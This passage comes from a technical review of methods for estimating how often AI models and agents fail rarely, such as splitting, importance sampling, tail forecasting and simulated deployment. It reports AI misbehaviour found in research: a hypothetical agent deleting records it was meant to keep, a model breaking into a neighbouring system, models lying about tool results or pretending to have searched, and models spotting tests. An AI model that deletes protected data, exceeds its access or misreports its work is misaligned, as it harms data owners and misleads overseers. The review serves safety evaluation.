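The number of copies cancels, and the sum over all bins is the same however the tester draws the bins. They can be random or change from one checkpoint to the next, as long as the tester chooses them using only what has happened so far and gives every occupied bin at least one place.

The bins do affect the precision. Each round of resampling adds a variance of

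$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b,$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of $\psi$ among the runs in bin $b$. If the runs in each bin all have the same prospects, resampling adds no error. If the tester instead puts all 1,000 runs in one bin, each checkpoint draws a new 1,000 from the old ones at random, and the 10 that skipped the rules might become 7 or 13. After ten such checkpoints, there is an 18% chance that no descendant of those 10 is left. Direct sampling would have kept them all.

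Even with sensible bins, splitting can miss a route to the action, such as the clean-up script that the storage agent sometimes writes after reading the rules. With the two bins above, half of the copies have read the rules, the same share as among runs under the previous section's proposal, so 97.5% of tests again miss the script and give an estimate that is too low. If splitting discarded every run that read the rules, it would never find the script.

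### What the tests measured

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story and estimated how often the next 20 tokens would score above a threshold on a toxicity classifier. Each estimate used 14,336 runs with a checkpoint every four tokens. In one opening, a girl finds a huge cabinet in the living room. The estimated probability of a toxic continuation after that opening was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million direct samples.

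| How the method formed its bins | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of one estimate, per 100,000 | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity score from the eighth token | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

With random bins, 91% of the estimates were zero. Binning by toxicity score was also less efficient than direct sampling, presumably because it is hard to tell from the first few words of a story how toxic it will become. The best bins in the table grouped partial stories by the model's activations, averaged over the tokens written so far. This suggests that the activations contain some information about how toxic a story will become before the toxicity appears in the text.

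The gain was still only a factor of about two, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was 1.6 times the probability itself. The average of 1.29 is within 4% of the direct count, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the direct count is based on about 13 toxic stories and so has a relative error of about 28%.

The best choice of bins also depends on the prompt. Across four story openings, the average estimate with toxicity-score bins was off by between 0.6% and 88%. A tester who needs the method because direct sampling would take too much compute has no reference value to compare the estimate with, and so couldn't tell whether the error for a given opening was small or large.

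The larger models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which answered harmful requests in up to 256 tokens. For three of the requests to Llama, the probability of a harmful answer was between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can estimate easily. For a request about disinformation, with a probability of 2.6%, the method's estimates from 1,024 runs had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, while the same number of direct samples would give 0.50. For the 0.25% request, the standard deviation was 0.07 points with the method and would be 0.16 with direct sampling, so the method seemed to help with the rarest of the three. However, each of the method's standard deviations comes from only five repetitions.

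Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the tester later widens the definition of the target action. The storage company might first count only calls with the mode set to "delete", then decide to include moving the records to a folder that empties itself overnight. A proposal trained on the first definition may hardly ever produce runs that move the records. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester can regrade the finished runs and add up the weights again, because the runs all come from the original policy. Liu and colleagues tested a wider definition by lowering the toxicity threshold for another story opening, which raised the probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Two methods that had trained proposals for the old threshold gave estimates of about 12 in 100,000, while Weighted Ensemble with activation-based bins gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5.

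Copying only the runs that look best can be worse than not copying at all. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that looks two tokens ahead from each partial text, scores how likely the target word is to appear, and copies the texts with high scores. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. After repeated copying, most of the texts descended from a few high-scoring beginnings, which left little variety in what followed. Weighted Ensemble partly protects against this by giving every bin an equal share of the places.

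### Editing finished runs

The method in Dorman and colleagues, called transition path sampling, also moves towards the rare event in small steps, but it edits finished texts instead of copying unfinished ones. Each edit regenerates the text from a random point onwards. If $s(y)$ is a score that is higher for texts closer to the event, the program aims to sample from

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}.$$

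For texts of equal length, it replaces $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda\,(s(y') - s(y))}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the program accepts every edit, and the texts follow the original model. At $\lambda = 1$, it accepts every edit that raises the score, and accepts an edit that lowers the score by 2 with probability 14%. The program increases $\lambda$ in ten steps, with 40,000 edits at each, then combines the texts from all ten settings and corrects for the tilt.

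When used to measure how hard TinyStories-8M's stories are to read, the method reached scores with probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach with about the same number of generated tokens. Doubling the number of edits still changed some of the probability estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

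Many of the texts with extreme scores were strings of repeated syllables. In one, a character's name begins "Trurururu" and the text soon becomes "ru" repeated dozens of times. This counts as hard to read because the formula treats long words as difficult. The probability is correct for the score as defined, but a tester might have wanted to know how often the model writes like an adult. Similarly, a score for the storage agent that counted erased files would favour runs that delete harmless temporary files.

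It is also hard to reach a route that shares nothing with the current text through small edits. Changing a run's early choices requires a cut near the beginning, which discards any later progress. To get from a run that archives the records to one that erases them with a script, the program would have to generate the whole script in one edit, unless half-written scripts also raise the score. Generating the whole script in one edit is about as unlikely as generating it in a direct run.

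This may be why the method missed the three rarest events that Yang and colleagues tried it on, even though each estimate used 128,000 texts and the score was higher for texts in which the target word was more probable. They warn that the chains can pass the standard convergence check without any hits. The check compares several independent chains of edits, and their results will match if they have all missed the same region.

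### Actions without warning signs

These methods all need a measure of progress. The ideal one is $\psi$, but that is as hard to calculate as the ideal proposal in importance sampling. The measure doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it separates promising runs from hopeless ones. Yang and colleagues point out that even a rough measure can be hard to find for an agent that deletes important data. Anyone can check afterwards whether the data is gone, but there is no natural score for how close a run came to deleting it.

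If the storage agent's whole 8-in-a-million chance of deletion comes from a single token in a single tool call, runs don't move towards deletion in stages. Every run is equally likely to end in deletion until that token, so copying some of them gains nothing. A tester who can see token probabilities would do better to read the probability of "delete" at that point.

Splitting suits longer sequences of actions, such as the one in which Anthropic's research model lost its target and ended up breaking into a neighbouring system. A program could recognise most of the steps from the tool calls and use them as stages. Before an abrupt deletion, warning signs might appear in the model's activations earlier than in the text, but the tests of Weighted Ensemble covered only stories and answers to harmful requests.

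Splitting an agent's run also means copying its surroundings. The prefix is the complete state for a model that only writes text, but an agent halfway through a task has also changed files and started programs. If 500 copies shared one simulated disk, the first to delete the records would leave nothing for the others to delete. Each copy therefore needs its own disk, identical to the original's at the moment of the split. If the agent has already moved half of the records but a copy starts with all of them in their original place, the copy's chance of deleting them may differ from the original's. The proof that the estimate is unbiased would then not apply, because it assumes that a copy has the same $\psi$ as its parent.

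In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, a program restores the agent's surroundings to an earlier step and checks the result. If another language model invents the tool results, the tester can copy that model's context along with the agent's. The tester can't copy a live service run by another company, so they have to replace it with a simulation or split the runs only before the agent contacts it.

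## Rare situations: when the danger lies in the input

In the tests of importance sampling and splitting so far, every run started from the same prompt. Reichherzer et al. and Yang et al. both consider only this case, where a failure is rare because the model seldom makes the random choices that lead to it. A failure can also be rare because the situation that triggers it seldom arises. For example, the storage agent might delete the records on an ordinary night because of an unlikely random choice, or it might usually delete them when a very unusual kind of night occurs.

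Let $P(c)$ be the share of errands on which the agent meets situation $c$. The probability that an errand ends in deletion is then

$$R = \sum_c P(c)\,P(a \mid c).$$

Two hypothetical versions of the agent both have an $R$ of one in 100,000. Version A deletes the records with that probability in every situation. Version B never deletes them when it can read the retention rules, but the rules are unreadable on one errand in 50,000, and then it deletes the records half the time.

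If the company reruns one ordinary errand three million times, it should see about 30 deletions by A and none by B. The rule of three then puts an upper bound of one in a million on B's deletion rate. That bound is correct for this errand, but B's rate across all errands is ten times higher. If someone instead hides the retention rules and reruns the errand 20 times, B deletes the records about ten times and A almost certainly never does. Either version would make about 30 deletions if it ran three million different errands once each.

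Changes in the environment also affect the two versions differently. If a faulty update makes the rules unreadable everywhere for a month, B deletes the records on half of that month's errands, while A's rate stays the same. But B is easier to fix, because a program can check that the rules are readable before starting the agent.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for dangerous situations for two simulated agents, a car that had to avoid walls and a humanoid that had to stay standing. They separated what a tester can choose, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting position, from the randomness in the agent and its environment. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from starting situation $x$. A tester who knew $f$ could test the dangerous situations directly, but failures were too rare to learn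 $f$ from them. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken only 300,000 episodes.

Earlier versions of each agent had failed much more often than the final version, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the earlier versions' records to predict which starting situations lead to failure. The network's estimates of how often the final agent fails can be wrong, as long as they rank the situations roughly in order of risk.

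To find a failure, they drew many starting situations, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the median agent, this took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 in the driving task, and 33 instead of 110,000 in the humanoid task. The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

Estimating the failure rate took much longer. For this they used importance sampling over starting situations, with a proposal that draws situation $x$ with probability proportional to

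$$P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when $f$ is known. If two situations are equally common naturally but one is 10,000 times as dangerous, it gets 100 times as many runs. To come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests, the estimate needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, reductions by factors of about 14 and 34. These savings are smaller than those from searching for a failure, because a search can stop at its first failure, while an estimate has to cover all the kinds of situation in which the agent fails.

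The storage company could similarly use the agent's earlier version, which deleted the records in 2.9% of runs, to learn which errands are dangerous. This works only if the retrained agent still fails on the same kinds of errand. Uesato and colleagues also reran each agent from the situations that had made it fail during training. This usually found a humanoid failure in fewer episodes than random testing did. For one of the five humanoid agents, however, it found none, even though that agent still failed from other positions. A test suite of past failures could miss a storage agent's remaining failures in the same way.

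### Random text as the input

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the randomness from the model altogether. Their models always pick the top-scoring token, so $P(a \mid c)$ is either 0 or 1 and all the uncertainty lies in the input. Given a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a yes-or-no test $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate

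$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

when the probability is too small for direct sampling. In their experiments, the event was that the model chose one particular token next. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently, for example English words or pieces of Python code, and the models had only one, two or four layers. About 4.3 billion random inputs per model and distribution supplied reference probabilities. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about 65,000 runs.

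Two methods apply importance sampling to the input. One calculates how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then samples the higher-scoring tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score. It can therefore find tokens that matter only in combination, and it did better than the first method on the larger models.

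A third method records the model's activations just before the output for $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target, so it never has to find an input that does. Suppose the target needs both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in one input in 10,000. Among 65,000 inputs, six or seven have each unusual part, but probably none has both. Among the 4.3 billion combinations, about 40 have both, which gives the right estimate of one in 100 million if the parts are independent. In practice the parts were not independent enough, and extra samples stopped helping before this method matched importance sampling.

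If $\mu$ is the true probability and $\hat\mu$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton score the error as

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate and 1.6 for one that is four times too low. On the four-layer model, the random walk averaged 1.48, the other importance-sampling method 1.92, and the recombination method 2.16. Giving the same answer for every token, with the best possible choice of that answer, scored 2.62. The methods were therefore better than direct sampling, but not accurate.

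Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for triggering inputs, because some are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a random-looking string computed from the text. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but we can calculate how often that hash should come up by treating the output as random.

The scores above depend on a correction that a real tester couldn't make. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, for which the formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids this by measuring the error as

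$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ determines how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low about as much as one that is ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's, and it penalizes the low estimate almost five times as much as the high one.

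The best method depended on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the paper's own method, which applies splitting to activations, had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A company with irreplaceable records may prefer that bias, since adding an unnecessary safeguard is better than risking the records.

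Splitting activations instead of texts avoids many of the zero estimates, but it may reach activations that no text can produce. Some of the measured error comes from the reference probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%.

Strings of independent tokens do not resemble the tasks a company gives an AI. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates probabilities for models as large as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its prompts are artificial too. The method uses randomly drawn numbers to select tokens from another model's vocabulary, then estimates how often the resulting prompts make the target model write far too much. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. They can be used to compare models under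 the same prompt distribution $P(c)$, but the paper cautions against reading them as rates in real use.

### Forecasting from the worst few queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a sample of the queries a model will receive and forecast the worst of a much larger number. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's output shows the target behaviour. This is $P(a \mid c)$ for that query. Even if all the sampled outputs were harmless, some queries came closer to producing harm than others, and the forecast uses the ten that came closest:

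1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the second.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where the highest score among $n$ queries should lie. This gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back into the probability $e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

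The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which makes $\ln S$ nearly linear for high scores.

Suppose the highest deletion probability is about $10^{-6}$ among 100 errands and about $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this method it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of errands. The forecast for the highest probability is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or one in 460, among 10,000 errands and one in 60 among 100,000.

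The same line helps to forecast the probability that at least one of $n$ outputs is harmful,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is closer to what the storage company wants to know. This probability can be high even if no single errand is especially dangerous, just as small risks at each step can add up over a long run.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful sentence, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed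 by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to those an agent might face. A model received 100,000 sets of standing instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When none of the sampled instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that such answers may not reflect what the model does in open-ended tasks.

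The method takes a lot of computation for agents. Computing the probability of a fixed sentence takes one pass through the model, but a deletion can come at the end of a long run and take many forms. If the company reruns each of 1,000 errands 100 times, an errand with a deletion probability of one in 10,000 will show no deletions 99% of the time, yet the forecast depends on telling such small probabilities apart. Importance sampling could help. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the probabilities from which they forecast the risk from unseen queries.

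### When the line is wrong

The forecasts assume that the riskiest queries still to come will fall on the line through the ten riskiest in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this assumption on real users' chatbot messages that were marked as toxic in moderation data. They based each message's score on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast underestimated the worst case.

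They trace the error to several causes. One is random variation in which queries the sample contains, which tends to inflate a forecast made from ten points. Another is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. A third is a rare kind of query missing from the sample, which makes the forecast too low.

A game in which a model must never reveal a password illustrates the last of these. Only 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that a program has optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When both happen, the line describes how the model handles ordinary attempts, but the worst case comes from the optimised ones.

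Forecasts from real messages can also be too high. In a separate analysis of much larger samples, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores. For a score very similar to the offensive-word one, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 messages, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum think some scores level off near an upper limit while the line continues to rise. A company therefore couldn't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin, because it wouldn't know whether the forecast was too high or too low.

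The paper's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. But the new passwords were tested with the same kinds of prompt as in training, including optimised attacks, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would be accurate for a kind of attack absent from training.

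### Finding a failure and knowing its frequency

Uesato and colleagues point out that the way to see a failure in the fewest runs is to find the most dangerous situation and run the agent there repeatedly. This is useless for estimating $R$, because the runs give no information about other situations or about how often this one arises.

Suppose a red team, whose job is to provoke failures, finds a wording of the errand that makes the storage agent delete the records in 90% of reruns. This wording adds 0.9 in a million to $R$ if one errand in a million uses it, but 9 percentage points if it comes from a popular template and one errand in ten uses it. The reruns look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to estimate how common the wording is. We can't use the number of attempts the red team needed either, since a more skilful team would have needed fewer.

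Wu and Hilton note that any search method can be turned into importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. To do that, the tester needs each input's probability under both the search and the distribution of interest. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on models that fail on one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 inputs. The failures cluster in certain kinds of input, so the method learns to sample those more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Its relative standard errors are about 1%. The correction is possible because the testers specified the distribution of inputs themselves. When a person thinks of a wording, its probability under the search is unknown, and the company may not know how often its users write it.

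A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues observe that a search can miss a behaviour because it looks at the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. A thousand harmless runs of randomly chosen errands would give the 0.3% bound, but a thousand failed attempts at provocation don't, because they aren't a random sample of errands.

How often the dangerous wording comes up in ordinary use matters less if someone wants the agent to fail. An attacker who learns the wording can use it every time, so $P(c)$ depends on how often attackers can write or alter the agent's instructions. The company should then fix the failure no matter how rarely its own staff would use that wording.

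### Situations missing from the records

The company can draw its test errands from its own logs, so that common situations appear as often as they did in the past. But if one errand in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, while a million errands will include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if the agent's behaviour on common errands is a poor guide to its behaviour on this kind, no forecast from the sample can predict what it will do.

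The company can at least estimate how often unfamiliar errands will come up. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the probability of drawing a new kind next is roughly the share of the sample whose kind appears only once. If 20 of the 1,000 errands are the only ones of their kind, about 2% of future errands will be unlike any in the sample. The agent might delete the records on all of them, so without further assumptions the upper bound on $R$ stays above 2%, however often the company reruns the errands it has. To justify a smaller upper bound, the company needs some reason to think that the agent will treat unfamiliar errands like familiar ones. The 2% also depends on how finely the company divides errands into kinds.

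This estimate still assumes that future errands come from the same mix as past ones. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption and didn't test what happens when it fails. They note that attackers adapt and that users may use models in new settings. They suggest repeating the forecast while the model is in use, since the highest elicitation probability among recent queries could give a warning before the first failure. Repeating the forecast helps only if the danger builds up gradually.

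Suppose the company moves to a storage provider whose "archive" command erases files after 30 days. The agent could then destroy the records on its first errand by archiving them, which used to be safe. No past errand contains this situation, so the company would have to build a simulated version of the new provider and run the agent there before the move.

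## How faithful the simulated world has to be

A simulation of the new storage provider is useful only if it responds to the agent much as the real provider would. *Simulator fidelity* is how closely the simulated environment matches the one the policy would face in reality. It matters because a single tool reply can change all of the agent's later choices.

The original storage agent deleted the records in 2.9% of runs. It rarely deleted them if it had read the retention rules, but did so 20% of the time if it had skipped them. Suppose the simulation's builder forgot to copy the page with the rules. The lookup now returns "file not found", and the agent carries on as if there were no rules. It deletes the records in 20% of these runs too, so the measured overall rate rises from 2.9% to 20%.

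A simulator flaw that lowers the estimated rate is harder to notice. The retrained agent deletes the records once in 100,000 runs if archiving works. Suppose the real service rejects the archive command on one errand in 1,000 because a temporary disk is full, and the agent deletes the records in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is then about 11 in 100,000. A simulator in which archiving always works will give 1 in 100,000, and more reruns will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

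Timing can also matter. If a real archive job takes 40 minutes and the agent has to finish by midnight, it may erase the folder instead because that is quicker. In a simulator that reports success at once, the agent no longer has that reason to erase the folder.

The agent might also ask a colleague whether anyone still needs the records. A language model playing the colleague will probably reply immediately and in full, whereas a real colleague might not answer until morning, or might write "just make room". *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulated environments, cites evidence that simulated users are too cooperative and too similar in style, which makes agents look more competent than they are.

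### Logs and snapshots

The easiest way to get realistic replies is to reuse the ones logged in the original run, but the log contains replies only to what the agent did in that run. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a log stops being useful when a different model takes over partway through a software-repair task. She rebuilt the working environment at a chosen step, let the second model continue, and compared its actions with the recorded ones. When the second model took over 30% of the way through, about three quarters of runs departed from the log at the next action. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched a situation the new run reached.

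A rerun can diverge from the log even if the model stays the same. In Gonuguntla's control runs at temperature zero, the smaller of her two models diverged from its own log 96% of the time after an early restart, and the larger one 53%. The problem is worse for the storage company because it wants to know about deletions. If the agent archived the records in the original run, the log has no replies for a rerun in which it deletes them.

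The alternative is to save the whole simulated environment and restart it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this works on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark made of simulated everyday apps. They reran each agent's recorded code without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed outputs, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, the number rose to 68.

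Most of the 26 extra mismatches were harmless differences in the text of login tokens, and only four involved different database contents. However, two reconstructions of one run passed every check and still behaved differently afterwards. In one, each of the 20 logins had produced a new token, while in the other they had all produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it for all of them. A short program that logged out and then used the first token could add a playlist in the first reconstruction but was denied access in the second. None of the checks had compared the list of cancelled tokens.

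A storage agent could have the same problem. If the restored environment treats the agent's login as expired, the archive command fails for a reason that didn't exist on the original night, and the agent may look for another way to free the space.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a related gap in snapshots that seemed perfect. Their simulated tools failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the agent. They restored each of 24 saved states five times and compared the copies with the original, uninterrupted run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers restored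 it, every copy matched the original run.

Whether this matters depends on what the rerun is for. An investigator who wants to reconstruct one particular run needs the same tool failures in the same places. Someone estimating a rate needs only failures of the right kind and frequency, so fresh random ones are enough. For estimating a rate, the agreement among the five copies is the more worrying result. Suppose the lookup of the retention rules fails 5% of the time, and the agent deletes the records in 20% of the runs where it fails and 2.9% of the runs where it works. The true rate of deletion is then 3.8%. If a thousand copies all start from the same random seed, the lookup fails in all of them or in none, so the company will measure a rate of about 20% or about 2.9%.

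Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue from their result that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should restart the agent from the relevant state, change only that part of the history, and let it continue. The investigator should also report how closely an unchanged restart matches the original. Two language models reviewed 41 papers on agent failures for studies that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it. One model found only one such paper, and the other found only three. The edited history also has to fit the state of the world. If an investigator removes a mistaken file transfer from the transcript but leaves the files where the mistake put them, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen.

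### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is the largest published comparison between simulated and real behaviour. It appeared in June with a technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method, Deployment Simulation, takes conversations that users had with the previous model, keeps everything up to a user's message, and replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model. A language model then grades the new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of tools. The share of answers showing each kind is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

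Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, could forecast 13 of these changes. It was right about seven of them, while the simulation was right about 12.

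The forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, were the strictest test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. (They had improved the simulation after the release, so the forecasts did not strictly precede it.) Four of the 20 categories show how much the quality varied:

| Incidents per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
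| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Its true rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given an error of about a factor of three.

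Williams and colleagues had registered a test of exactly that comparison, and the simulation did not pass it. For a forecast $p$ and an observed share $\hat\theta$, the score was

$$-\left[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest when $p = \hat\theta$. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). This score gives most weight to frequent behaviours. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

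Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation's forecast was off by a smaller factor than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. The simulation is therefore more useful for detecting large changes than for refining estimates of stable rates.

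Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error, the simulated environment and changes in what users ask. They had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour came from the environment or from chance. Then they compared these answers with its answers to the previous model's prompts, which isolated the effect of users asking different things. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that they generated the answers with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, and they have since corrected this.

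This is encouraging, because software differences are easier to fix than changes in what users ask. It also shows that even a small departure from reality can matter. The simulation used real prompts and the right model, yet differences in the surrounding software seem to account for most of a 21-fold error.

OpenAI puts the limit of the method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of that size, such a behaviour appears once on average, and 37% of samples contain none. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing risky conversations more often and correcting for it, as described earlier, but have not yet tried this. OpenAI used the same kind of resampling before releasing GPT-5.5 and warned that the results reflect one point in time, since both the traffic and how it is processed change.

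### Whether the simulation looks like a test

A model may behave better if it recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the simulated conversations could be recognised as tests. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

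Remarks about being tested for good behaviour appeared in the model's reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of runs of a set of tests for scheming. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of the scheming runs.

Using real prompts removes most of the obvious signs of a test, at least in chat. But a storage agent's run would contain many more simulated replies than a ChatGPT answer does, and any of them could reveal the simulation.

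People without access to OpenAI's private traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat prompts, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to more models. For the six categories closest to agents' work, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Short conversations about everyday questions are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has tools and a long task.

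### Simulated tools for coding agents

OpenAI also applied the method to its own employees' coding agents. The researchers took about 120,000 recorded runs of agents based on GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the very harm they wanted to forecast, so another language model made up the tools' replies. At first this model had little to go on. The researchers then gave it four aids:

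- the original run, so that it could give the same reply to the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
- a database of past commands and the replies they received
- read-only access to network services

The original run also contains tool failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues want the simulator to reproduce these because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulator whose tools always worked would probably make the agent look safer than it is.

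In a test of realism, another model saw the shared beginning of a run followed by the real ending and the simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. Separately, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often with simulated tools as it had in real use, with the difference just about within the margin of error.

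This is good evidence that the simulated endings usually look right. For rare actions, it helps to ask how large a difference such a test could miss. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and simulated worlds give to any event. A judge that looks at only one of the two endings can already reach a success rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2},$$

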